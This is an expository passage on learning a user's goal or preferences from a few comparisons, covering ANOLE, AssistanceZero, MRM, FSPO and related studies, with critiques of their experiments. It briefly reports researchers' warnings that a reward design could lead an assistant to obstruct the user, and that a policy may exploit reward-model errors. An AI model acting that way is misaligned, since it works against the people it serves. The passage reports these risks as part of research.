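Suppose the hidden goal on the circle is to the north, east, south or west. The agent can ask five questions, and at most one answer will be wrong. Each candidate starts with volume 6, because there is one way for all five answers to be right and five ways for exactly one to be wrong, so the total volume of the four candidates is 24.

In each question, the user sees two walks and picks the one that ended nearer to the goal. Comparing a walk to the north-east with one to the south-west separates the north and east candidates from the south and west ones. Either answer leaves the two candidates consistent with it at volume 5 and reduces the other two to 1, so the total becomes 12. A question that separates one candidate from the other three leaves a total of either 16 or 8, depending on the answer.

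The totals for the two possible answers add up to the current total, so choosing a question with a smaller total for one answer means a larger total for the other. ANOLE picks the question whose larger total is smallest, which is the most even split it can find. If an uneven first question lowers the total only to 16, the best second question can still leave 9. Three more questions can bring a total down to 1 only if it starts at 8 or less, so the agent can no longer be sure of finding the goal.

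In the table below, the goal is to the north and the user gets the first answer wrong.

| Question | Answer | North | East | South | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| North-east or south-west? | South-west (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| North-west or south-east? | North-west | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| West or centre? | Centre | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| North or centre? | North | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

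After the first answer, eliminating the candidates it contradicted would have left only south and west. ANOLE keeps north as a candidate with a low volume, and the later answers bring it back. It finds the goal with one question to spare. Five questions are always enough with at most one mistake, up from two without mistakes. With eight points on the circle, allowing for one mistake raises the minimum from three questions to at least six.

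The count $m_z$ has to include the latest answer. Ren and colleagues' printed definition stops one question earlier, apparently by mistake. That definition would give a total of 20 after either first answer, but the two totals must add up to 24. Their proof uses the correct count.

### The price of tolerating mistakes

ANOLE's pool has to be small enough for the questions to narrow it down to one candidate. Ren and colleagues used ten questions, which can halve the total volume at most ten times, so the total can't start above $2^{10}$, or 1,024. They allowed for two wrong answers, which gives each candidate a starting volume of $1+10+45=56$. By their formula, the pool then holds only 18 candidates.

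The table applies the same formula to other settings. The last two columns give the chance that more answers are wrong than the agent allows for, assuming errors are independent.

| Wrong answers allowed | Candidates | Chance of more, 20% error rate | Chance of more, 6.2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 89% | 47% |
| 1 | 93 | 62% | 12% |
| 2 | 18 | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 5 | 12% | 0.2% |

Ren and colleagues' main experiments used a 20% error rate, so about 32% of runs contained more mistakes than ANOLE allowed for. ANOLE can still succeed in those runs because it picks the best match regardless of the volumes, but success is not guaranteed. Allowing for a third mistake would leave room for only five candidates, a coarse set for a robot that might have to walk in any direction.

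Even with two mistakes, the guarantee could easily fail. The 18 candidates have a total volume of 1,008, so nearly every question has to split them evenly, and 100 random pairs of clips may not include one that does. The preference predictor's own errors also count toward the two mistakes allowed.

### How ANOLE performed

The experiments used six simulated control problems in which a robot had to match a hidden direction, speed or location. Each agent could make ten queries, and the simulator returned the wrong answer 20% of the time.

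ANOLE did clearly better than two simpler ways of choosing questions, random choice and greedy binary search. Greedy binary search ignored every candidate that an answer had already contradicted and chose questions that split the rest evenly.

Ren and colleagues also gave PEARL a new encoder that took pairs of clips instead of rewards, with each pair ordered by the user's preference. They trained one version with correct answers and another with 20% of the answers flipped, so that it could learn to expect mistakes. Both did worse than ANOLE's matching procedure with random questions. Much of ANOLE's advantage over PEARL therefore seems to come from checking explicit candidates against the answers, and using Berlekamp's volume to choose questions adds to it.

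The volume helps mainly when people make mistakes on easy questions, for example by misclicking or misunderstanding. With no errors, greedy binary search did as well as ANOLE, but ANOLE's lead grew as the error rate rose to 30%. In another test, the simulated user followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it made mistakes mainly when two clips were about equally good. Most pairs were easy to tell apart, so errors were rare and all three ways of choosing questions did about equally well.

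Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE with human answers on three of the problems, with 20 runs of ten questions each. In one, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards or backwards. In another, a simulated ant had to do the same, and in the third, the ant had to run in a given direction. The participant saw the robot's path on a flat map, with an arrow showing the assigned goal. On average, 6.2% of the answers were wrong, and ANOLE did better than it had with the 20% error rate.

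The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Two of the three problems have only two possible tasks, so one correct answer is enough to identify the task. The participant also judged the clips against an arrow on the screen, which is easier than working out one's own preferences.

### Comparisons in a transformer's context

ANOLE compares the candidates by an explicit rule. A transformer could instead learn to infer the task from comparisons in its context, as it can from rewards. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to do this with two kinds of feedback.

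With step-wise feedback, the context records two possible actions at each step and which one was better. The agent then takes the better action. An attempt in the dark room, the hidden-goal grid described earlier, lasts up to 100 steps and so needs up to 100 comparisons. With trajectory-wise feedback, the context records two complete attempts and a single label showing which was better.

The simplest of their methods, DP²T, is a Decision-Pretrained Transformer that uses comparisons in place of rewards. Training it still requires the best action as a label, which two other methods don't need.

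**ICPO** (In-Context Preference Optimization) uses step-wise feedback. For a state $s$ and context $D$, it trains the policy $T_\theta$ to raise

$$\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log T_\theta(a^+|s,D)-\lambda\log T_\theta(a^-|s,D)\big]\Big),$$

where $a^+$ is the preferred action, $a^-$ is the rejected one, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. It adapts direct preference optimization, a method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, reduces the pressure to avoid rejected actions. Otherwise the policy could do well on this objective by shifting probability to other bad actions.

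**ICRG** (In-Context Reward Generation) uses trajectory-wise feedback, which labels the preferred attempt in a pair. One transformer learns to estimate a reward for every step so that the preferred attempt gets the higher total. On a new task, it uses a labelled pair to estimate the rewards for another attempt. A second transformer takes that attempt and its estimated rewards as context and acts as if the rewards were real.

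The tests used unseen goals in the dark room and unseen targets for a robot arm in Meta-World. With step-wise feedback in the dark room, a Decision-Pretrained Transformer that received true rewards did best, but ICPO and DP²T matched it when the context came from a fairly skilled agent. On the robot arm, ICPO beat both. Trajectory-wise feedback gave weaker results, as expected from a single label. On the arm, ICRG beat DP²T and still outperformed the agents that supplied its context if those agents were poor or mediocre.

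The simulator, not people, generated all the training and test labels from the true reward, with some randomness. It based the step-wise labels on how much each action would help an agent that behaved optimally from then on, which a person would rarely know. In a small pilot, GPT-4.1 labelled 100 pairs of dark-room attempts without a mistake, but the prompt included the goal's location. Several smaller open models did poorly, mainly because they could not count how often an attempt visited the goal.

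Training also took many labels. With 80 training goals and 1,000 attempts per goal, the dark-room data contained up to 8 million step-wise comparisons. The trajectory-wise data contained 400,000 comparisons, or 5,000 per goal. Dong and colleagues argue that their approach spreads a normal labelling budget over many tasks. But in the 2017 study of human preferences, several hundred to several thousand comparisons were enough to train an agent from scratch on one task.

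It is also unclear how much the agents learned from the preferences. The robot arm's observations include the target position, so the agent had little to infer, and ICPO's win there is weak evidence of adaptation. In the dark room, the attempts came from policies that mixed optimal and random moves, so the paths alone give some information about where the goal is. Shuffling the preference labels at test time would be a simple way to separate what the agents learned from the labels from what they learned from the paths.

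### Inferring the goal from what the user does

Answering even ten questions takes time. When a person and an agent work side by side, the person's actions are also evidence of what they want. For example, an agent that sees someone lay out four walls can start on the roof without asking.

An *assistance game* describes this situation formally. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. If the person follows a fixed policy, the assistant faces a POMDP with a hidden task, as in meta-RL. But the assistant never observes the reward, and learns about the task from the person's actions instead.

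*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The user has a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, far too many to list as candidates, but houses have regular structures that the assistant can learn.

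Laidlaw and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, but it barely worked. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the user from acting.

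AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by simulating many possible continuations before each move. A recurrent network takes the history of both players' actions and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each action the assistant might take;
- the future reward it expects;
- the probability of each block type at each place in the finished house;
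- the probability of each action the user might take next.

The search uses the last two to simulate what would happen. It draws a likely user action and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. If the network gives a block an 80% chance of being right, placing it earns an average reward of $0.8-0.2=0.6$. At 40% the average is $-0.2$, so the assistant usually does better to wait for more evidence. During training, the simulator has the blueprint and can correct the network's predictions. On a new house the weights stay fixed, so the assistant adapts only through the memory in its recurrent layers, and without those layers it was no help.

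### A simulated user that behaves like a person

Training required far more games than volunteers could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated user. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, with an experienced player as the helper in half of the sessions, and compared several ways of imitating the five people. The table shows how much of a house each type of user finished when building alone.

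| User | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |
| AlphaZero, trained to maximize reward | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |

The AlphaZero user built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation user predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. The user that combined imitation with search was closest to real people overall, and training with it generally produced the best assistants. Assistants trained with reward-maximizing users did worst.

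With this combined model as the user, AssistanceZero reduced the user's block placements and removals from 245 to 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house. An assistant that had learned by imitating the human helper built 3% and hardly reduced the user's work. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the recordings available for imitation included only nine sessions with a helper.

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three helpers. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When the user removed one or two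 wrong blocks, it often removed the similar ones.

This is better evidence of adaptation to real people than ANOLE's human test, because the houses were new and the possible goals were far more varied. However, the blueprint gave every participant a precise, fixed goal, which people often lack when they ask for help. The approach also needs a user who does part of the work, so it offers little to someone who wants to hand over the whole job.

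### Goals outside the training range

ANOLE draws its candidates from the region of the training tasks so that the policy never receives an unfamiliar $z$. If the user wants something outside that region, ANOLE still picks the closest candidate. A high number of contradicted answers could serve as a warning, because if even the best candidate contradicts four answers out of ten, either the user is making many mistakes or the right task isn't among the candidates.

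Practicing without rewards can prepare an agent for more goals. Grigsby and colleagues tested a hybrid agent on reaching hidden targets across 50 Meta-World environments, a goal its training had never rewarded. When the agent inferred the goal through its reward-free component, it kept improving well beyond the two episodes used in training. It stayed near chance when it relied on what it had learned from training rewards. Even with the reward-free component, though, the agent needed numeric rewards at test time to infer the goal.

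Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, replaced those rewards with comparisons. Their agent first learns from recorded behaviour without any rewards. It learns a list of features for each state and a policy that can pursue any weighted combination of them, where the weights are the latent task variable $z$. If $b^+$ and $b^-$ are the average features of the preferred and rejected clips, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

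$$P(\text{preferred clip wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z\cdot(b^+-b^-)}} .$$

The agent searches for the $z$ that best explains the user's choices. With the features fixed, the loss is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The search covers a continuous space with up to a few hundred dimensions, while ANOLE's covers 18 points.

Covering so many goals takes more feedback. The standard budget was 2,000 comparisons per task. On a four-legged robot, cutting it to 200 lowered returns by only about 10%, but 200 comparisons is still 20 times ANOLE's budget. Performance also fell gradually when 20% of the answers were wrong. Most of the labels came from a simulator, but Yang and colleagues also tested three datasets with human labels. Their method clearly beat the best alternative on one, narrowly beat it on another, and lost to it on the third.

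The search alone was often not enough, and much of the performance depended on further training for each task. On four tasks with a two-legged walker, the search alone earned an average return of 533, against 254 for the best competing method. Also adjusting the features and the policy to the task raised this to 763. In a simple navigation problem, the search alone earned only 69, compared with 338 for the best competitor and 571 for the fully adjusted agent. On the walker, overtaking the strongest competitor took about an hour, which is acceptable for teaching a robot a new job but slow for adapting to a personal preference.

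### When the environment changes too

ANOLE assumes that only the goal differs between tasks, while the robot's body and surroundings stay the same. Yang and colleagues' agent likewise learns each task in the environment where that task's recordings were made, and AssistanceZero's search relies on an exact model of what each block action does. But a robot in a customer's home may have to adapt to a slippery floor while also learning what the customer wants.

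Reward-free practice alone doesn't teach a policy to adapt. Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements. When they varied wind and gravity in training, its average position error under the trained conditions was 132.7, compared with 117.2 for an agent trained without the variation. The policy had learned a compromise between conditions. Letting the agent estimate the current conditions from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5 and also helped slightly in conditions outside the training range.

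ANOLE could use a similar estimate of the dynamics, as Ren and colleagues suggest. Its questions would also need to change, because a clip recorded on a dry floor may show a turn that the robot can't make on a wet one. Nobody yet knows how well people's answers to such questions would guide the robot.

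## Learning one person's reward from a few comparisons

ANOLE used a person's answers to pick a goal for an existing policy. Another approach is to adapt a reward model to the answers and then train the agent on its scores. The answers are labelled examples, so the inner loop is supervised learning, which avoids the noise of policy gradients. A reward model can also score behaviour that no existing policy produces, so the agent can learn a new skill.

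The drawback is that turning the scores into behaviour takes another step. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* notes that a developer can either train the policy on the scores or leave it unchanged and use the scores to choose among its outputs. A robot that can't yet do the task needs the training, but a language model can already write both a formal and a casual reply, so choosing between them may be enough.

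### A reward model that starts from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied MAML to the reward model of a simulated robot arm. They pretrained it on comparisons from ten Meta-World tasks, so that a few gradient steps would fit it to a new one. On the new task, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It acts for 5,000 time steps, then asks for 8 to 20 comparisons between short clips of its behaviour.
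2. It resets the reward model to the pretrained weights and adapts it to all the answers so far.
3. It uses the adapted model to assign rewards to stored experience, and trains the policy on them with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm.

The reset matters because MAML trains one starting point to adapt well, and the model leaves that point after the first batch of answers. A version that kept updating the same weights did worse.

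Hejna and Sadigh tested their agent against PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns each task's reward from scratch and had used up to 50,000 comparisons on these tasks. They cut the number of comparisons for each task by a factor of 20, leaving between 200 for closing a window and 2,500 for the hardest task, sweeping an object into place. Their agent still ended up as good as one trained on the true reward on five of six unseen tasks, all except pressing a button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from this many comparisons.

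The method reduces the number of comparisons needed only for the new task. Pretraining used 1.5 million comparisons, which the simulator labelled from known rewards. This approach suits a company that already has many robot tasks with reward functions, but it doesn't help one without any.

### Questions that people could not answer

The smaller budgets made it practical to use human answers, but people often couldn't tell apart the two clips they were asked to compare, a problem that simulated answers had hidden. The method favors pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree, because those answers should be the most informative, but the clips often differ only by a slight bend in one joint. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions, drew more of the pairs at random, and allowed more training between batches.

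One expert, who knew the method and the benchmarks, then trained agents on four tasks. The limits, counting skipped questions, were 36 comparisons for moving a point to a goal, 48 for reaching with a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The pretrained agents generally did better than PEBBLE. On the window and door tasks, the questions from the pretrained agents were also easier to answer, because the arm was already interacting with the objects and the clips looked different from each other.

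PEBBLE failed completely on the window task but made real progress on the door task, probably because an arm can close a door by slamming into it. The pretrained reward model had learned to reward grasping the handle first, which made the task harder than necessary. Earlier tasks can therefore bias an agent against an easy solution. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning the reward from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

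Four people, all familiar with robot learning, also gave feedback on the reaching task, answering 48 comparisons per agent. The pretrained agent beat PEBBLE for each of them, but its performance fell when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

Hejna and Sadigh's test on a physical robot arm used simulated comparisons instead of human answers. They trained policies in simulation, with up to 200 comparisons for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block, and then transferred them to the robot. On average, the arm stopped about 6 cm from its two reaching goals, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. It left the block an average of 19 cm from one goal and 6 cm from the other, compared with 28 and 17 cm for PEBBLE. All four averages were clearly better than PEBBLE's, but they missed the study's thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

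### Meta Reward Modeling: two numbers per user

Cai and colleagues carry the same idea over to language models, with each user as a task. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), gives user $i$ the reward

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply and the $\phi_k$ are base reward functions that all users share. The outer loop trains the base functions and the initial weights. The inner loop changes only the user's own weights, in one gradient step, and the main experiments used just two base functions.

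Suppose one base function measures formality and the other brevity, and both weights start at 0.5. (The real functions are learned and have no such labels.) A user chooses a reply that scores 1 lower on formality and 1 higher on brevity than the alternative. The initial weights give the two replies equal scores, so the model predicts this choice with a probability of 50%. A gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to 0 and 1. In another pair with the same differences, the briefer reply now scores 1 higher overall, and the predicted probability that the user chooses it rises to 73%.

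MRM also gives more weight in the outer loop to users whose preferences it still predicts poorly after adaptation. It multiplies each user's held-out loss $L_i$ by $\sigma((L_i-\tau)/\gamma)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, the threshold $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If a batch has two users with losses of 0.9 and 0.5, $\tau$ is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. Stronger emphasis, with $\tau$ set so that only the hardest tenth of users lay above it, lowered accuracy both overall and for the hardest users.

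### How much of the gain is personal

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on two datasets of real choices. PRISM contains conversations between 1,287 people and language models, about six per person. The other dataset contains 40 annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries. Half the people in each dataset were left out of training. The model adapted to each of these new people using half of their PRISM conversations or 50 of their summary comparisons.

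The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's choice, averaged over 20 random splits. The Reddit column is for training with 100 comparisons per user.

| Method | What represents the user | PRISM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | Nothing | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | Past comparisons, fed to a transformer | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | A vector inferred from past comparisons | 64.0% | 67.7% |
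| PAL | A mixture of shared prototypes | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | Weights on shared reward functions, without meta-learning | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | A written description of the user | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| MRM, older embeddings | Meta-learned weights on shared reward functions | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| MRM, newer embeddings | The same | 65.2% | 69.6% |

In the main PRISM result, which covers familiar and new users together, MRM scored 65.3% and the pooled model 64.4%. But that version of MRM used newer embeddings than most of its competitors. The embeddings are lists of numbers that an existing reward model computes from each prompt and reply. With the older embeddings, MRM scored 64.9%, so its lead over the pooled model with the same embeddings is 0.5 points rather than 0.9, or one extra correct prediction in every 200. Cai and colleagues mark only the version with newer embeddings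 as significantly better than the best competitor.

The ablations, which used the older embeddings, suggest that meta-learning mainly keeps personalization from reducing accuracy. Without meta-learning, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same as LoRe and below the pooled model. Fitting a few weights to a handful of choices can therefore be worse than not personalizing. Removing the extra emphasis on hard users lowered accuracy to 64.5%, and replacing the base functions with a single adaptable network lowered it to 63.8%.

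Another experiment varied the number of base functions, which gives a rough idea of how much the user's own weights contribute. With only one function, a user's weight can scale the scores but can't change which reply wins unless it turns negative, so the model makes essentially the same choices for everyone. Adding a second function improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more brought no noticeable gain. Most of MRM's accuracy therefore seems to come from preferences that people share.

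### The users served worst

MRM correctly predicted only 37.9% of choices for the tenth of PRISM users for whom it was least accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing. If this result reflects those users' real tastes, reversing the model's predictions would improve its accuracy for them.

Much of the shortfall could be due to chance, however. Each person had test data from only about three conversations, and the worst tenth consists of whoever happened to score lowest. Even if the model were right 65% of the time for every user, with ten test comparisons each, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%. A better check would use one set of comparisons to identify the badly served users and another to measure the model's accuracy for them.

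Chance affects every method, so the differences between them are more informative. Removing the extra weight on hard users lowered the score for the worst tenth of new users from 37.9% to 37.2%, and removing meta-learning lowered it to 36.1%. MRM therefore helps these users a little, but far too little to close the gap with other users.

### Turning scores into replies

Cai and colleagues measured predictions and did not train a policy or generate text. They warn that a policy may exploit errors in a reward model, and that a reward learned from one person's few choices is especially likely to contain errors.

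The simplest way to use such a reward is best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the language model writes $N$ replies and the reward model picks one. One language model can serve every user without being trained separately for each. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured the potential gain on tasks where the user's own text was available, scoring each candidate by its overlap in wording with that text. Results kept improving as $N$ grew when they selected the candidate with the highest overlap score, but levelled off almost at once when they used general-purpose reward models to select it. The language model was already producing replies close to what the user would have written, but the reward models failed to select them.

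Their solution is a ranking network with 1 to 30 million parameters, compared with about eight billion for the reward models. Its inputs are the language model's internal representations of the request, the user's history and the reply, so it doesn't have to process the text again. It picked better replies than the general-purpose models on all nine datasets. The network can also steer a single reply as the language model writes it, by shifting the choice of word wherever the model's next-word prediction is uncertain. Steering avoids writing $N$ replies but recovers only part of the benefit.

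The ranker needs no comparisons from the user, but it does need a history. Overlap in wording is also a narrow measure of what people want, since a user may well prefer a reply they wouldn't have written.

### FSPO: comparisons in the prompt

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model to a new user without changing its weights. The prompt contains several of the user's past comparisons, each labeled with the reply they chose, followed by a new question. Meta-training draws a user, puts some of their comparisons in the prompt, and trains the model on another comparison from the same person. This is in-context adaptation, as in RL², except that each task is a user rather than a maze.

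The main version uses a loss called IPO, a relative of direct preference optimization. Let $x$ be the whole prompt, $y_w$ the reply the user chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $h$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen reply than that of the rejected one. The loss pulls $h$ towards a fixed target, whereas a Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. With the recommended $\beta$ of 0.005, the target is 100, which is a total over all the words in both replies. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ acts as a built-in reward model, so one network both predicts the user's choices and writes replies for that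 user.

In an optional step, the model describes the user before it answers. From a few choices, it might infer that someone values nature and personal contact over technology, and then suggest volunteering at a community garden. Singh and colleagues train this step by rewarding descriptions that are close to the true one, which is available because the training users are synthetic. A service could store the description and reuse it, which would also shorten the prompt.

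### Making synthetic users diverse and consistent

FSPO's training data contain more than a million comparisons, all from simulated users. The largest of its three domains, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas built from age, location and gender, and covers everyday questions such as what to cook or watch.

The replies have to differ enough for users to disagree about them. When Singh and colleagues sampled repeatedly from one model, the replies had a mean similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means identical. They then asked for several viewpoints on each question and had a model write a reply from each viewpoint. A question about learning to cook might lead to a video, a recipe book or a class. Using this method with several models reduced the similarity to 0.71.

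Each persona's choices also have to be consistent. If a description doesn't mention diet, the labelling model may pick vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The comparisons in the prompt are then of little help in predicting the next choice, and meta-training teaches the model to ignore them. When a description didn't settle a choice, Singh and colleagues had a model choose at random and add a fact that explained the choice. They then relabelled the comparisons with the fuller description. This reduced the average entropy of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13, roughly equivalent to going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split when the same question is asked repeatedly.

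They also discarded labels that changed when the two replies swapped places, and regenerated data if the personas disagreed too much. Without some overlap between users, the model could not apply what it learns from one to another.

### FSPO on simulated users

The table shows how often GPT-4o, given the persona's description, preferred each method's reply to one from the unmodified base model, Llama 3.2 3B. The personas and questions were new.

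| Method | Win rate on Roleplay |
|---|---|
| Comparisons in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO without personalization | 72.4% |
| FSPO, eight comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | 90.3% |
| Base model given the true description | 90.9% |

Tuning the model on everyone's preferences together gives more than half of FSPO's gain over the base model. FSPO's win rate rose with the number of comparisons, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, so it needed more than four to overtake a model with no information about the user.

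These tests favour users who resemble the training set. In the movie-review domain, where users varied in sentiment and length, the win rate was 80.4% for combinations in the training data and 73.6% for new combinations of the same traits. GPT-4o also helped write the questions, refine the personas and judge the replies, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o's predictions of what such people want.

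Singh and colleagues also used FSPO to predict real choices in PRISM, and it got 82.8% right, compared with 61.7% for unpersonalized IPO. This is hard to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' comparison, in which a pooled model scored about 64% and no personalized method exceeded 65.3%. Different base models and data splits might explain part of the discrepancy. Comparisons from a single conversation may also have appeared in both the prompt and the test, which would be worth checking. Until someone compares the methods on the same split, the 21-point gain is weak evidence that FSPO is so much better.

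### FSPO with fifty people

For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person labelled nine comparisons, which went into FSPO's prompt, and then chose between replies from FSPO and another model to 11 new questions. The researchers matched the replies for length, format and number of viewpoints. FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the base model and 72.3% against a model trained with supervised learning to imitate replies from the preference data.

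These results show that training on simulated preferences can produce replies that real people like better, but not that personalization was the reason. Neither baseline had been preference-tuned on FSPO's comparisons, and on simulated users, a model tuned that way without personalization beat the base model 72.4% of the time. The same general improvement could account for the whole human result.

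Two further comparisons would have settled this. One is FSPO against unpersonalized IPO, with the same judges. The other is a wrong-user control, in which a participant sees replies based on somebody else's nine answers. This control would have been easy to add, because nine comparisons allow only 512 patterns of answers and the study's software had already prepared replies for every pattern.

### When reversed labels change little

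One experiment gives reason to doubt that models use the labels in their prompts. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took personalized reward models that are given a user's past comparisons in the prompt and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The altered history described a user with the opposite tastes, yet on average 86% of the models' correct predictions stayed the same. Some replies are better for nearly everyone, so some predictions should stay the same, but far fewer than 86%.

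The models did use the prompt. On one dataset, a model's training accuracy was 97% with the past comparisons and 48% without them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models picked up other clues, such as which questions the user had asked before. FSPO could be open to the same shortcut, because some Roleplay questions depended on the persona's age, location or gender, and the human study also chose questions by demographic group. Reversing the labels in FSPO's prompts would be an easy way to test for this.

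Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store the comparisons in a small set of temporary weights $W$ for each user. Let $k^+$ and $k^-$ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies, and let $v$ be a direction associated with high reward. Each comparison changes the weights by

$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^{\top}.$$

When the model scores a new reply with representation $k$, the stored comparisons add $\eta\,v\sum_i(k_i^+-k_i^-)^{\top}k$ to its internal output. This raises the score if the new reply resembles those the user chose and lowers it if the reply resembles those they rejected. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of this term, so the update depends on them. The update takes one forward pass and no backpropagation, and it improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

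### What yes-or-no answers leave out

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a theoretical limit on learning from comparisons in a prompt. They assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. For each past comparison $l$, let $d_l$ be the difference between the two replies' features, and let $z_l$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which reply won. A simplified one-layer transformer predicts the answer for a new pair with difference $d_q$ as

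$$P=\sigma\Big(\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}z_l\,d_l^{\top}U\,d_q\Big),$$

where training fixes the matrix $U$. Past comparisons effectively vote on the new pair, and those with similar differences count more.

The average vote does not grow in proportion to the strength of the preference. With a single feature and differences of $\pm1$, the average of $z_l d_l$ approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$ as comparisons accumulate, which is 0.46 for a user with $\theta=1$ and only 0.96 for one with $\theta=4$. If training sets $U$ to be exactly right for the first user, the model predicts that the second will choose their favourite 89% of the time, but the true rate is 98%. More comparisons don't help, because a fixed $U$ can't be right for both users.

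Sun and colleagues prove this only for the one-layer model, though they describe it as a fundamental limit of binary labels, even for expressive transformers. In their setting, ordinary logistic regression would recover $\theta$ from enough varied comparisons, so the limit comes from how this transformer uses the labels. With only a few comparisons, random error is probably a bigger problem than this bias.

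Their solution is to record how long people take to answer. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when they have a strong preference. If $u$ is the difference in reward between the two options, then

$$u=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]},$$

where $t$ is the response time. For $u=1$ the averages are 0.46 and 0.23, and for $u=4$ they are 0.96 and 0.12, so the formula recovers both values.

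Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, using choices that 42 people made between pairs of snacks. The table gives accuracy on participants who were not in the training group.

| Comparisons in the prompt | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The gain at 16 comparisons is substantial for a signal that takes no effort from the user. However, the proof averages the answers and times of many people with identical tastes, and the snack experiment also grouped several participants as one new "type", whereas a single user answers each question once. For chatbot replies, most of the response time is probably spent reading, and this would have to be separated from the time spent deciding.

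### Getting more from few labels

Data from other users can also help a system learn more from a few answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) treats earlier users much as ANOLE treats candidate tasks. Its method shows pairs of screen designs to a new user and keeps a probability for each earlier user that reflects how closely the two people's tastes match. It picks the pairs expected to most reduce uncertainty about the match. It then predicts the new user's choices from the stored labels of similar users, without changing any weights. Someone unlike all the earlier users would still be given the closest available match.

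*PerSPL* (2026) instead adds unlabelled replies from a shared pool. A reward model adapted to the user's few comparisons predicts which of these replies the user would prefer, then trains on its predictions together with the real labels. This requires no extra work from the user, but the predictions are based on the same few comparisons, so training on them could reinforce an early mistake about the user's preferences.

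### Weights, prompts or adapters

The methods differ in how much feedback they need, how many resources they use per user, and how far they can move from what they learned in training. An adapter is a small trainable module that a developer adds to a frozen network. Here, each user has a separate adapter.

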